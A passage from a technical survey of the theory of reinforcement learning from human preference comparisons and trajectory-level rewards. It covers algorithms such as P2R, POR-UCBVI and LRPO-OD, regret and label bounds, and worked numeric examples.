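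Another version is for cases where only the final policy matters. It centres the random weights on zero instead of on the current estimate, so it explores without regard to how well it performs. After about κd³/ε² rounds, it can produce a policy within ε of the best, but the policies it runs before then may be very poor.

### Asking for fewer comparisons

Labels from people are often harder to get than additional trajectories, so PR-LSVI requests a label only for some pairs of trajectories. For each pair, it draws two sets of reward weights from its current distribution and computes the difference in reward between the trajectories under each set. It requests a label if, averaged over such draws, the two differences are further apart than a threshold ε.

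For normally distributed noise, this average is 1.13 times the noise level times the uncertainty of the pair. The quantity that was hard to maximise over all policies is easy to compute for two existing trajectories.

A higher threshold saves labels but increases regret. If ε = 1/K^b, with b at most 1/2, the regret grows like K^(1−b) and the number of labels like K^(2b). For a million rounds, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

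| b | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many labels. For a simpler problem without transitions, Sekhari and colleagues (2023) had already proved that no algorithm can achieve a trade-off between regret and labels that scales better with K.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' second algorithm, LRPO-OD, also reduces the waiting. It collects unlabelled pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would increase the determinant of the design matrix by a chosen factor. It then selects pairs from this batch one at a time, each time taking the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops when labelling the selected pairs would increase the determinant as much as labelling every pair in the batch once. Raters can label the whole selection in parallel.

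With three features of length at most 1, 10,000 rounds and a factor of 2, the learner needs at most about 35 batches, and the regret bound grows only by a constant factor. There is no guarantee of fewer labels in the worst case, since the lower bound rules that out for regret of order √K.

The task in the experiments was to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The ordinary algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. A program generated the preferences from the task's true reward. The learner compared five pairs of 150-step trajectories in each of 30 rounds, so it used at most 150 labels. In ten runs, all the versions performed about as well as PPO with the true reward, which used about 4.9 million reward values. LRPO-OD reached the highest performance with the fewest labels.

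The comparison shows that a learner may need little feedback when its reward model has a suitable form. It does not test whether the method works when people make mistakes in their feedback, and balancing a pole is an easy task for PPO once it has a good reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose testing the method next on harder tasks and with real human feedback.

### Raters who are wrong or inconsistent

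All these methods assume that every label comes from the same hidden scores. Shi and colleagues consider a setting with M raters. In each episode, all the raters label the same pair of trajectories, and each rater's chance of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from the correct one. The differences can change over time and depend on earlier episodes, but for each rater their sizes add up to at most ω over K episodes.

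Regret here measures how much less often the learner's trajectories beat the reference than the best policy's would. The bound is of order √(K/M) + ω, leaving out the dependence on problem size and the regret from learning transitions. Adding raters averages out random noise but doesn't remove errors they share. It also doesn't help the learner estimate transitions, because all M labels describe the same two trajectories.

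An example shows why the term ω is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but all raters answer by flipping a fair coin. Each rater is wrong by only ω/K, and only when the learner picks the better action, so the errors stay within the limit. The labels contain no information about which action is better. If the two actions are equally likely to be the better one, the learner loses ω/2 on average.

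The limit on errors is strict. With 10,000 episodes and four raters, √(K/M) is 50, so shared errors start to dominate when ω exceeds about 50, which is an average error of half a percentage point per comparison. If the average error is five percentage points, ω is 500 and extra raters hardly help.

Pooling the labels can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a standard optimistic learner that trusts the pooled labels has regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 for ω = 50. The errors bias the estimate, but the confidence region allows only for random noise, so it may exclude the truth. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, because errors there do the most damage. It needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and it must search all policies, including those that use the whole history, for the one with the highest optimistic value.

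Methods that recover scores from preferences treat disagreement between raters as error, but sometimes there are no correct scores to recover. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rater who prefers whichever robot state is better on two of three criteria, among position, speed and stability. Such a rater can prefer state A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

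In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) allow preferences to form cycles and let an adversary change them from one episode to the next. Their learner compares two options at every state it visits, rather than two whole trajectories, and the pair it shows can affect the next state. One example is a website that recommends two items and records which one the user clicks. They evaluate each option by its Borda score, the chance that it beats a randomly chosen opponent, which is defined even when preferences form a cycle.

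With A options per state and known transitions, the best possible regret is of order (H³SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when K is large. It grows faster than √K because an option's Borda score depends on how it compares with every other option, including poor ones, so the learner must keep making comparisons that it would otherwise avoid. Making N of these comparisons adds about N to the regret and leaves an error of about 1/√N in each of the K episodes. The total, N + K/√N, is smallest when N is about K^(2/3).

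This regret includes a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2.7 for 20 steps, because the pair affects the next state. In the hardest problems, the comparisons that would reveal the best option also send the learner to bad states for the rest of the episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave adversarial comparisons of whole trajectories as an open problem.

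## Turning comparisons into scores for a standard algorithm

The methods in the last section build comparisons into the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues instead leave the algorithm unchanged and place a preference-to-reward interface (P2R) between it and the rater. When the algorithm needs a reward, P2R computes it from comparisons. If this adds little overhead, existing results about ordinary rewards carry over to preferences.

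### The preference-to-reward interface

The interface starts with one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy and compares other trajectories with it. It also keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface

1. returns the earlier value if it has already scored τ;
2. otherwise checks how much the candidates disagree about the gap in score between τ and τ₀;
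3. returns any candidate's value for the gap if they disagree by less than 2ε₀, a tolerance set in advance;
4. otherwise has the rater compare τ with τ₀ m times, returns the gap that would produce the observed share of wins, and drops the candidates that no longer fit.

With the logistic function, a win share of w corresponds to a gap of ln(w / (1 − w)). Suppose τ₀ in the three-step example is LLL and every candidate is a sum of step rewards.

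| Trajectory | Wins against LLL | Reward returned | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLL | 62% | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| LRL | 40% | −0.41 | −0.4 |
| LLR | 55% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| RLR | Not asked | 0.69 | 0.7 |

The answers for RLL and LLR determine the gap for RLR to within a small error, so the rater never has to judge RLR. The returned rewards are gaps from τ₀ instead of true totals, but the best policy is the same.

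P2R leaves exploration to the algorithm and queries the rater only when the candidate reward functions differ on something the algorithm has reached. Querying about every trajectory would give the rater far more work, and training would have to stop each time to wait for an answer. Fitting a complete reward model before training would avoid the waiting, but it requires data about the situations a good policy will meet, and collecting that data is itself an exploration problem.

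The returned rewards can be wrong by up to 2ε₀. The interface returns the same value every time, so these errors don't average out as noise would, and the algorithm must tolerate them. This is easy for problems with small tables. If every step reward is wrong by at most ε/(4H), every policy's value is wrong by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best under the wrong rewards is then within ε of the best under the true ones.

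### Episodes and questions

With P2R, an algorithm needs about as many episodes as it would with true rewards. If it tolerates errors of up to g, the number of comparisons is at most of order

d²κ²/g²,

leaving out logarithms. If rewards are linear in known features, d is roughly the number of unknown weights. The interface needs to ask about at most d trajectories, with about dκ²/g² comparisons for each. The proof gets κ² because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the fact that nearly certain answers vary very little. The standard errors given earlier for good/bad labels suggest that κ would be enough.

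UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus tolerates errors of order ε/H. Combined with P2R, it needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² comparisons. But UCBVI needs a reward at every step, so in this result the rater compares single state–action pairs rather than whole trajectories.

For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this comes to 320,000 episodes and about 17 million comparisons, before constants and logarithms. With roughly 40 state–action pairs to ask about, the interface repeats each question about 400,000 times, and the proof requires an independent answer every time. A single person would probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a variant in which one rater ranks many copies of the same two items. Independence is more plausible with a large crowd of raters, if σ describes how the crowd's answers are divided.

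With whole trajectories, the interface returns one total reward per episode, so the algorithm must be able to learn from totals. Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which keeps every combination of rewards and transitions that fits the data well and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. The number of comparisons then grows like d³κ²/ε². A modified version, P-OMLE, fits the rewards directly to the comparisons, which replaces d³ with d times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. Neither version comes with an efficient way to search through all the policies and models.

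UCBVI-TS also learns from totals and can plan efficiently, but Wang and colleagues don't analyse it with their interface. They do give a general way to make any algorithm tolerate small errors in the rewards. Before passing on a reward, the interface replaces it with a random one that is either 2H or −2H and has the right average. A small enough error in the original reward changes the probabilities of these two values so little that the whole run is almost as likely to succeed as before. However, the error has to be smaller than one divided by the number of episodes, which takes many comparisons. If the number of episodes grows like 1/ε², the bound on comparisons grows like 1/ε⁴.

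### When the link function is unknown

The interface needs σ, called the link function, to convert 62% into a gap of 0.49. Wang and colleagues prove that without σ, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even when every transition and comparison probability is known exactly.

Their example has three outcomes. The first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic function can explain these figures, but so can a link that rises with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and about half as steeply after that. The two links imply different scores:

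| | Logistic link | Other link |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Outcome 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Gamble: 61% outcome 1, 39% outcome 3 | −0.02 | 0.005 |

The learner should choose outcome 2 for certain under the logistic link and take the gamble under the other link. (The published proof swaps the two probabilities, and the example doesn't work that way.) The choice of link matters little here, since the two links disagree only if the gamble's chance of outcome 1 is between 60% and 62%.

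The problem is worse if the rater never makes mistakes. Suppose outcome 1 always beats outcome 2, and outcome 2 always beats outcome 3. The scores could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between outcomes 1 and 3 is worth −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second. Consistent answers show only the order, so the method depends on raters being inconsistent about close calls. If nothing in the environment is random, the order is enough, because the learner can choose the highest-ranked trajectory.

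*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids this problem by having the rater compare two batches of trajectories. The rater is more likely to choose the batch with the higher average score. In the example above, comparing a large batch of outcomes from the gamble with a batch of outcome 2 would show which choice is better on average, whatever the link function is.

In each round, their algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and collects several pairs of batches from the old and new policies. If the new policy wins most of the comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. It needs to know only which of the two policies is better. Zhang and Ying prove that it approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy overall.

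The batches may need to be large. With D trajectories of H steps in each batch, the method can reliably detect differences in value of about H/√D, ignoring constants and logarithms. Detecting a difference of 1 with 20-step trajectories therefore takes about 400 trajectories per batch. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch accurately.

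### Preferences that come from no score

No link function can turn comparisons into scores if the preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky found such inconsistencies in people's choices in 1969 experiments cited by Wang and colleagues. They therefore change the goal to finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Suppose trajectory A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each usually loses to one of the others. A policy that picks A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7 wins half of its comparisons against each one. It picks A least often, although A has the most lopsided win, because C does best against A and loses to B only 60% of the time.

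Such a policy is a von Neumann winner. If two players both use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can win more often by changing policy while the other keeps theirs. A von Neumann winner always exists if policies may randomise.

When scores exist and transitions are not random, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest score, but with random transitions the two can differ. In the last section's example, one policy always scored 0, while the other averaged 1.2 but won only about 42% of comparisons between trajectories. If these are the only two policies, the von Neumann winner is the one that scores 0. Making the von Neumann winner the goal removes the need for a link function, but the size of a rare success no longer counts.

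To find this policy, Wang and colleagues set up a game between two learners, each in its own copy of the environment. After each pair of trajectories, the learner whose trajectory the rater prefers scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the rater judges only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each learner can treat its score as an ordinary reward at the end of the episode. These rewards seem to change over time because the opponent keeps learning, so each learner runs an algorithm designed for rewards chosen by an adversary. If both learners' regret grows more slowly than K, the average of their policies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

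This is efficient for small tables, taking about S²AH³/ε² episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it takes about 320 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to find a policy that no opponent beats more than 55% of the time. If the rater judges the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use another version of OMLE. Its bound doesn't contain κ because the algorithm never converts probabilities into scores.

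### Raters whose mood changes

A rater's standards can also shift during an episode. Someone whose chatbot has misunderstood two requests may be too impatient to rate the third answer fairly. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the rater an internal state, such as happy, frustrated or amused, that the learner can't see.

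The rater gives a label at p of the H steps, and p = 1 covers the case of one label at the end. The hidden reward at a labelled step depends on the environment's state, the action and the rater's internal state, and the chance of a good label depends on that reward. The learner tries to maximise the sum of the hidden rewards. To make the problem manageable, Kausik and colleagues assume that the internal state is a fixed but unknown function of the history. The learner then only has to find, from a known class of candidates, the function that gives the reward for each history, without identifying the internal state itself.

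A policy without memory can do badly here. In one example, the environment has two states, the episode starts in state 1, and each later state is random whatever the agent does. The rater is satisfied only if the agent takes action 2 until state 2 first appears, and action 1 from then on. An agent in state 1 at the third step therefore needs to know whether state 2 appeared at the second step. Without memory, it fails in at least a quarter of episodes, so its regret over K episodes is at least K/4.

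The simplest fix is to treat the whole history as the state and run UCBVI on that. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this raises the factor √(SA) in UCBVI's regret bound from about 6 to about 10¹⁶. Most of this increase is unnecessary, because only the rater's judgment depends on the whole history, while the next state depends only on the current state and action.

POR-UCBVI, their variant of UCBVI, uses the history only where it matters. In each episode, the learner

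1. fits a reward function of the history to past labels by least squares;
2. estimates transitions from ordinary visit counts, one for each state–action pair;
3. gives each trajectory a reward bonus, equal to the largest disagreement between reward functions that still fit the labels, added up over the labelled steps;
4. adds the usual kind of bonus for uncertain transitions;
5. plays the policy, out of all those that may use the history, with the highest total in the estimated model.

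With high probability, its regret is at most

Õ( [ p(H√(SA) + S√(HA)) + Σ √(d(c + H)) ] √K ),

where the sum runs over the labelled steps, d has the same meaning as in P2R's bound, and c is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The extra H inside the root is there because the reward bonus must hold for every possible history, like the transition bonus of Chatterji and colleagues. A separate guarantee for each policy would cost far more, since the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories.

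For one label per episode and the sizes above, the transition term is about 216√K, compared with 693√K in the published bound of Chatterji and colleagues. The term is smaller mainly because Kausik and colleagues cap a policy's total transition bonus at 4. The notation also omits κ, which multiplies the second term in the full proof. Step 5 is as hard to compute as the planning step in Chatterji and colleagues' first algorithm.

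The history can still make learning slow if the class of reward functions is large. Kausik and colleagues use a version of the combination lock with H dials and A positions on each. If the only label comes after the last dial, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(A^H K). If each correct dial clicks when all the earlier ones are right too, a person who hears every click can solve the lock one dial at a time, with at most A tries per dial. The bound for POR-UCBVI remains exponential even with clicks, because the algorithm learns the reward at each step separately and can't use what it has learned about earlier dials. An algorithm that estimates the values of successive steps together can avoid this.

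### When both policies count

POR-UCBVI learns from labels on single trajectories. To use it with comparisons, one could treat each pair of trajectories as one trajectory in an environment made of two copies of the original. The comparison then becomes a good/bad label for the pair, whose hidden score is the first trajectory's score minus the second's.

Kausik and colleagues prove that this fails unless all policies are equally good. An algorithm that learns well in the doubled environment maximizes the difference in scores, so it ends up playing the best policy against the worst. In the three-step example, it would settle on RLR, which scores 1.9, against LRL, which scores 0.8. The regret, averaged over the two policies, then stays at 0.55 per round however long the learner trains.

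Their working reduction needs access to an optimistic algorithm's internal set of models that are still plausible. The learner first keeps every policy that is best under at least one of these models. From these policies, it plays the pair whose difference in value varies most across the models. This generalises the method of Pacchiano and colleagues and works for the same reason. Learning differences in score is not much harder than learning the scores themselves, since d grows by a factor of at most about nine.

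The regret of both policies then has the same order as that of POR-UCRL, an algorithm closely related to POR-UCBVI, when POR-UCRL learns from labels on single trajectories. A second version of the reduction works with bonuses like those of POR-UCBVI.

The methods differ in what they need and in whose losses they limit:

| Method | What it needs | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| P2R | Any algorithm that tolerates small errors | Quality of the final policy |
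| P-OMLE | A modified optimistic algorithm | Regret of the new policy, but not of τ₀ |
| Reduction of Kausik and colleagues | The plausible models inside an optimistic algorithm | Regret of both policies |

Which one matters depends on whether the second trajectory affects anyone. If τ₀ is an old recording of a simulated robot, showing it again does no harm. If a chatbot shows users two answers and one always comes from a poor policy, those users get a bad answer in every comparison.

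### How far comparisons can replace rewards

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards. Their conclusion is convincing for the number of episodes needed, provided that preferences come from scores through a known link function and that only the final policy matters. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues likewise extend an algorithm for outcome rewards to comparisons and prove the same kind of guarantee.

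The claim is much weaker for the number of questions a rater must answer, especially when trajectories are long. When totals can differ by 20, κ is about 5 × 10⁸ and the factor κ² in P2R's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Much of this difficulty comes from comparing every trajectory with the same reference, τ₀. Suppose τ₀ has a score of 2 and two good trajectories have scores of 12 and 13. The first loses to τ₀ once in about 22,000 comparisons and the second once in about 60,000, so telling them apart takes a very large number of answers. If the rater compared the two directly, the better one would win 73% of the time.

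A learner that observes the rewards doesn't have this problem. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) takes an algorithm that trains language models from comparisons and adapts it to direct rewards, which removes the exponential factor from its bound. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the exponential factor could also be reduced for comparisons by using the link function's slope near the relevant gaps instead of its smallest slope anywhere.

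*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for language models that give one answer to each prompt. The learner trains for a while against a fixed opponent, then makes the policy it has learned the next opponent. When an answer leads its opponent by at most 1 point, its loss in score relative to the best possible answer is at most 20R times its loss in the chance of winning, where R is the range of the scores. This is because a slightly better answer falls on a steep part of the curve, where small differences in score noticeably change the chance of winning, and a far better answer wins noticeably more often against the same opponent. The number of comparisons therefore grows only polynomially with R. The result treats each answer as a single choice, so it doesn't cover a learner that must also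 explore an environment with unknown transitions.

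## Exploration in large state spaces with one reward per trajectory

UCBVI and most of its variants rely on visit counts, which are useless for a robot whose camera almost never captures the same image twice. Every action keeps the same large bonus, so the bonuses no longer guide exploration.

The robot has to treat similar images alike to learn anything. Chen and colleagues studied how a learner can do this when it receives only one reward per trajectory. They found an algorithm whose guarantee does not depend on the number of states. They also found a problem in which seeing only the total reward makes learning exponentially harder.

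### Candidate functions instead of tables

Function approximation replaces the table of values with a function, such as a neural network, that computes a value from a description of the state. In the theory, the learner starts with a set of candidate value functions and a set of candidate reward functions. In this section, d measures the size of these sets and is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.

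Realizability means that the sets contain the true functions. For example, if the value of a robot's position falls at a constant rate with distance from a charger, the set of linear functions of that distance contains the true value function. It probably doesn't if a wall stands between the robot and the charger.

Bellman completeness is a stronger condition. It requires that planning one step backwards from any candidate, even a wrong one, gives another candidate. Suppose a state is a number x between 0 and 1, the candidates are all straight lines in x, and every action moves x to x². If the true value at the next step is the same everywhere and the reward is a straight line, then the true value at this step is also a line, so realizability holds. But planning back from the wrong candidate f(x) = x gives x² plus the reward, which is not a line. (Chen and colleagues let the results of planning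 lie in a third, larger set.)

These conditions do not limit how much there is to explore. For that, Chen and colleagues use coverability, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. For each state–action pair, take the highest probability with which any policy under consideration can reach it at step h. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities, at the step where the sum is largest:

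C_cov = max over h of Σ (max over π of the probability that π reaches (s, a) at step h).

Each probability is at most 1, so C_cov is at most SA, but it can be much smaller. If the robot moves among 10 rooms with 4 actions, and every image shows which room it is in, then C_cov is at most 40, however many different images there are. This holds even if the images include scenery that changes by itself, such as the weather outside a window. The combination lock with two actions has a coverability of only 4, because each step has two states, one on the right path and one dead end. But if every sequence of choices leads to a different state, thirty binary choices give a coverability of about a billion.

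### One objective for values and rewards

Chen and colleagues scale rewards so that a trajectory's total lies between 0 and 1. In each round, their learner chooses a value function f and a reward function R together, to maximise

λ · f₁(s₁) − (Bellman loss of f and R) − (label loss of R).

The first term is the value that f gives to the starting state, and λ sets how optimistic the learner is. The label loss is Σ (R(τ) − y)², where y is the observed total and R(τ) the total that R predicts. The Bellman loss checks whether f and R are consistent with each other. It starts from the squared mismatch

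( fₕ(s, a) − Rₕ(s, a) − fₕ₊₁(s′) )²,

summed over all recorded steps, where fₕ₊₁(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state.

This mismatch can be large even for the correct functions, because chance affects the next state. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or 1. The action's true value is 0.5, so the squared mismatch is 0.25 every time. A wrong candidate that assigns 0.5 to both next states has no mismatch. The learner therefore subtracts the smallest squared mismatch that any candidate for the current step can achieve with the same next-step values. For the correct functions this is also 0.25, so their loss falls to zero. Bellman completeness ensures that the subtracted amount reflects only chance.

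In each state, the new policy π takes the action with the highest value under f. The learner then runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows π for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. The reference can be any policy, such as one that always takes the same action. After T rounds, the learner returns one of its T policies at random.

The three-step example shows why switching helps. Let π always choose R and let the reference always choose L:

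| Steps under π | Trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RLL | 1.7 |
| 2 | RRL | 1.3 |
| 3 | RRR | 1.5 |

Only step 2 changes between the first two episodes, and the total falls by 0.4. Only step 3 changes between the last two, and the total rises by 0.2.

### Why the bound depends on coverability

The proof uses the same subtraction for errors in R. If the learner follows π for h steps and then the reference policy, the expected error in the predicted total is the error from the first h steps plus the average error that the reference policy will add from there. Subtracting the same quantity for h − 1 steps cancels all the earlier errors and leaves

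error at step h + (average later error from s′) − (average error from s onwards),

where both averages assume the reference policy. This expression involves only one transition, from s to s′, and the error in the total is the sum of H such terms. The data therefore need to cover single transitions rather than whole trajectories, which can be exponentially more numerous. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie had earlier used a similar argument for fixed datasets.

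The proof also measures the Bellman error of f using the learner's own R rather than the true rewards. Trajectory totals don't determine the reward at each step, so f can have a nonzero Bellman error under the true rewards even when its policy is optimal.

As in UCBVI, optimism limits the learner's loss to the error in its own predictions. If a new policy has a large error, it must be reaching situations that the earlier data cover poorly. Low coverability means that policies overlap a lot in what they reach, so this can't happen often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average loss over T rounds is at most

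H · ( d/λ + λ · C_cov / T ).

The best choice, λ = √(dT/C_cov), makes this about H√(C_cov · d/T). Bringing the loss down to ε takes about C_cov · d · H²/ε² rounds, and each round has H episodes, so the learner needs on the order of

C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

episodes. With a reward at every step, Xie and colleagues proved a comparable bound with H² for an existing optimistic algorithm called GOLF. Seeing only totals adds one factor of H, because each round now takes H episodes instead of one.

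For the robot with 10 rooms, 4 actions and 20 steps, with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3 billion episodes. That number doesn't grow with the number of images, but it is hardly practical. If the best candidates are wrong by up to ε₀, the loss can also rise by an amount of order √C_cov · H² · ε₀. In this example, an error of only 0.0001 could add about 0.25 to the loss.

The guarantee covers only the final policy, because most exploratory episodes follow the reference policy for some of their steps. There is no known efficient way to maximise the objective over general sets of functions, and the minimisation inside the Bellman loss makes this harder. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and so far their method has mostly influenced other theoretical work. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), for example, cites it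 as particularly relevant to its own algorithm.

### Getting stuck after fitting rewards first

Chen and colleagues constructed a small problem in which a simpler method never finds the best policy. The method fits a reward function to the trajectory totals, then gives that function's step rewards to an ordinary optimistic algorithm.

An episode has two steps, and the learner always moves from the first state to the second. Its choice at step 1 makes no difference, so only the choice between action 1 and action 2 at step 2 matters. There are two candidate reward functions:

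| | Step 1 | Step 2, action 1 | Step 2, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Action 1 is better, but the two reward functions predict the same total for action 2. The last two columns give the squared mismatch that each of the four candidate value functions adds to the Bellman loss whenever the learner takes action 2.

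| | Value at start | Step 2, action 1 | Step 2, action 2 | Mismatch, true rewards | Mismatch, false rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q¹ (correct) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Q² | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Q³ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Q⁴ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0 |

The learner keeps every value function whose total mismatch is below a limit and follows the most optimistic one. It starts with Q³, takes action 2 and receives 0.39. Both reward functions fit this perfectly. Suppose the fitting procedure returns the false one. The mismatch of Q³ then grows by 0.04 per episode until the learner rejects it. By then the learner has also rejected Q¹ and Q², whose mismatches are at least as large. Only Q⁴ remains, and it also assigns the highest value to action 2. The learner therefore never tries action 1 and loses 0.01 in every episode.

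With the joint objective, the learner escapes even if the reference policy also takes action 2. It too starts with Q³, but after about 5λ episodes the accumulated mismatch outweighs the high starting value. Two combinations then fit the data perfectly: Q¹ with the true rewards, which predicts 0.40, and Q⁴ with the false rewards, which predicts 0.39. The learner picks the first, takes action 1 and receives 0.40, which rules out the false rewards.

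The example depends on the fitting procedure choosing the false rewards every time, so a learner that broke ties differently might avoid the failure. It also doesn't rule out every method that fits rewards before planning. UCBVI-TS fits rewards first too, but it adds noise wherever the totals leave the rewards uncertain, while the learner in this example keeps one fitted reward function and ignores the other one that fits equally well.

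### A simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions

If each action always leads to the same next state, the learner doesn't need a separate reward function. The true value of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state, so the reward is the difference between the two. Adding up these differences predicts the total for any trajectory:

R_f(τ) = Σ [ fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) ].

In the three-step example, the true values are:

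| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| R | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For LLL, the formula gives (1.4 − 1.2) + (1.2 − 0.3) + 0.1 = 1.2, the correct total. This equals the best possible total, 1.9, minus the losses from the wrong choices, 0.5 at step 1 and 0.2 at step 3.

In each round, the learner chooses the f that maximises λ · f₁(s₁) − Σ (R_f(τ) − y)² and plays the resulting policy for one episode. This method doesn't use the Bellman loss or its inner minimisation, and it doesn't need the completeness condition, only that the candidates include the true value function. In the example where the other learner got stuck, Q¹ and Q⁴ both predict 0.39 for action 2, so the learner again chooses Q¹ and tries action 1.

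The bound is of order C_cov · d · H⁴/ε² episodes, a factor of H more than before, even though each round now takes only one episode. With random transitions, this method can fail because the differences in value also depend on which state the agent happens to reach. In the earlier example, where an action earns nothing but leads to a state worth 0 or 1, the true values would imply a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 for that action. Writing text token by token has deterministic transitions, but coverability can be enormous because every different beginning of a text is a different state.

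### From totals to comparisons

To learn from comparisons, Chen and colleagues replace the squared label loss with the logistic loss. They compare each trajectory that switches from π to the reference policy with another that follows the reference policy throughout. The first term of the objective becomes

λ · ( f₁(s₁) − average of R over the reference trajectories ).

The subtraction restricts optimism to the policy's advantage over the reference policy. Otherwise, the learner could increase the objective by adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory, even though this changes no comparison between trajectories.

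Learning from preferences takes the same order of episodes as learning from total rewards, apart from a factor that depends on how steeply preferences respond to reward. If the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is σ(β · difference in total reward), the proof gives a factor of 4e^(2β)/β², which is about 30 for β = 1 and about 19 million for β = 10. As with P2R, the outcomes of comparisons with a fixed reference become nearly certain once the learner's policy is much better than the reference.

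### A problem where totals are exponentially worse

Chen and colleagues also proved that a well-behaved form of reward can't simply replace low coverability. Their example has only two steps, and the learner knows all the transitions.

The environment hides a direction v, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The learner picks a direction a from a known list that includes v, and then moves to a state that records its choice. Its action at step 2 has no effect. Write x for the inner product of a and v, which is 1 if they are the same and smaller otherwise. No two directions on the list have an inner product above 2/3. The average rewards are

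step 1: ( 1 + x + max{0, x − 2/3} ) / 3
step 2: ( 1 − x ) / 3.

| x | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a = v) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

With per-step rewards, even a poor choice is informative, because the reward at step 2 shows how close the choice was to v. The learner can combine measurements from different directions to estimate v, and needs about d²/ε² episodes. When the learner sees only the total reward, x cancels and every direction except v has the same average total, so the learner can only try the directions one after another.

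The list can contain about 1.5^(d/2) directions. For d = 200 and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁷, while d²/ε² is 4 million. Any algorithm given only totals needs at least on the order of e^(cd) episodes, for some constant c > 0, to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with probability at least 3/4.

The function max{0, x} is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is common in neural networks. The totals turn the problem into a ReLU bandit, in which the learner chooses a direction and sees a signal only if that direction is close enough to the hidden one. Here it must be within about 48 degrees, and in 200 dimensions a random direction has less than one chance in 10²⁵ of being that close.

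This doesn't contradict the positive result, because coverability is also exponential in this problem. Each direction on the list is a different action at step 1, so C_cov is at least as large as the list, and the bound of C_cov · d · H³/ε² is no better than trying every direction. With per-step rewards, a learner can succeed either because policies reach a limited range of situations or because the form of the rewards lets it generalise between situations. A learner that sees only total rewards keeps the first advantage, with a bound larger by a factor of H, but can lose the second.

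### The trajectory eluder dimension

An earlier approach, from *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), places its main condition on how labels depend on whole trajectories. It uses the eluder dimension of a set of functions, which measures how long a learner can keep encountering inputs whose values it can't reliably predict from earlier ones. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for each input, two candidate functions nearly agree on all earlier inputs but clearly disagree on that one. For linear functions of d features, it is about d, up to a logarithm.

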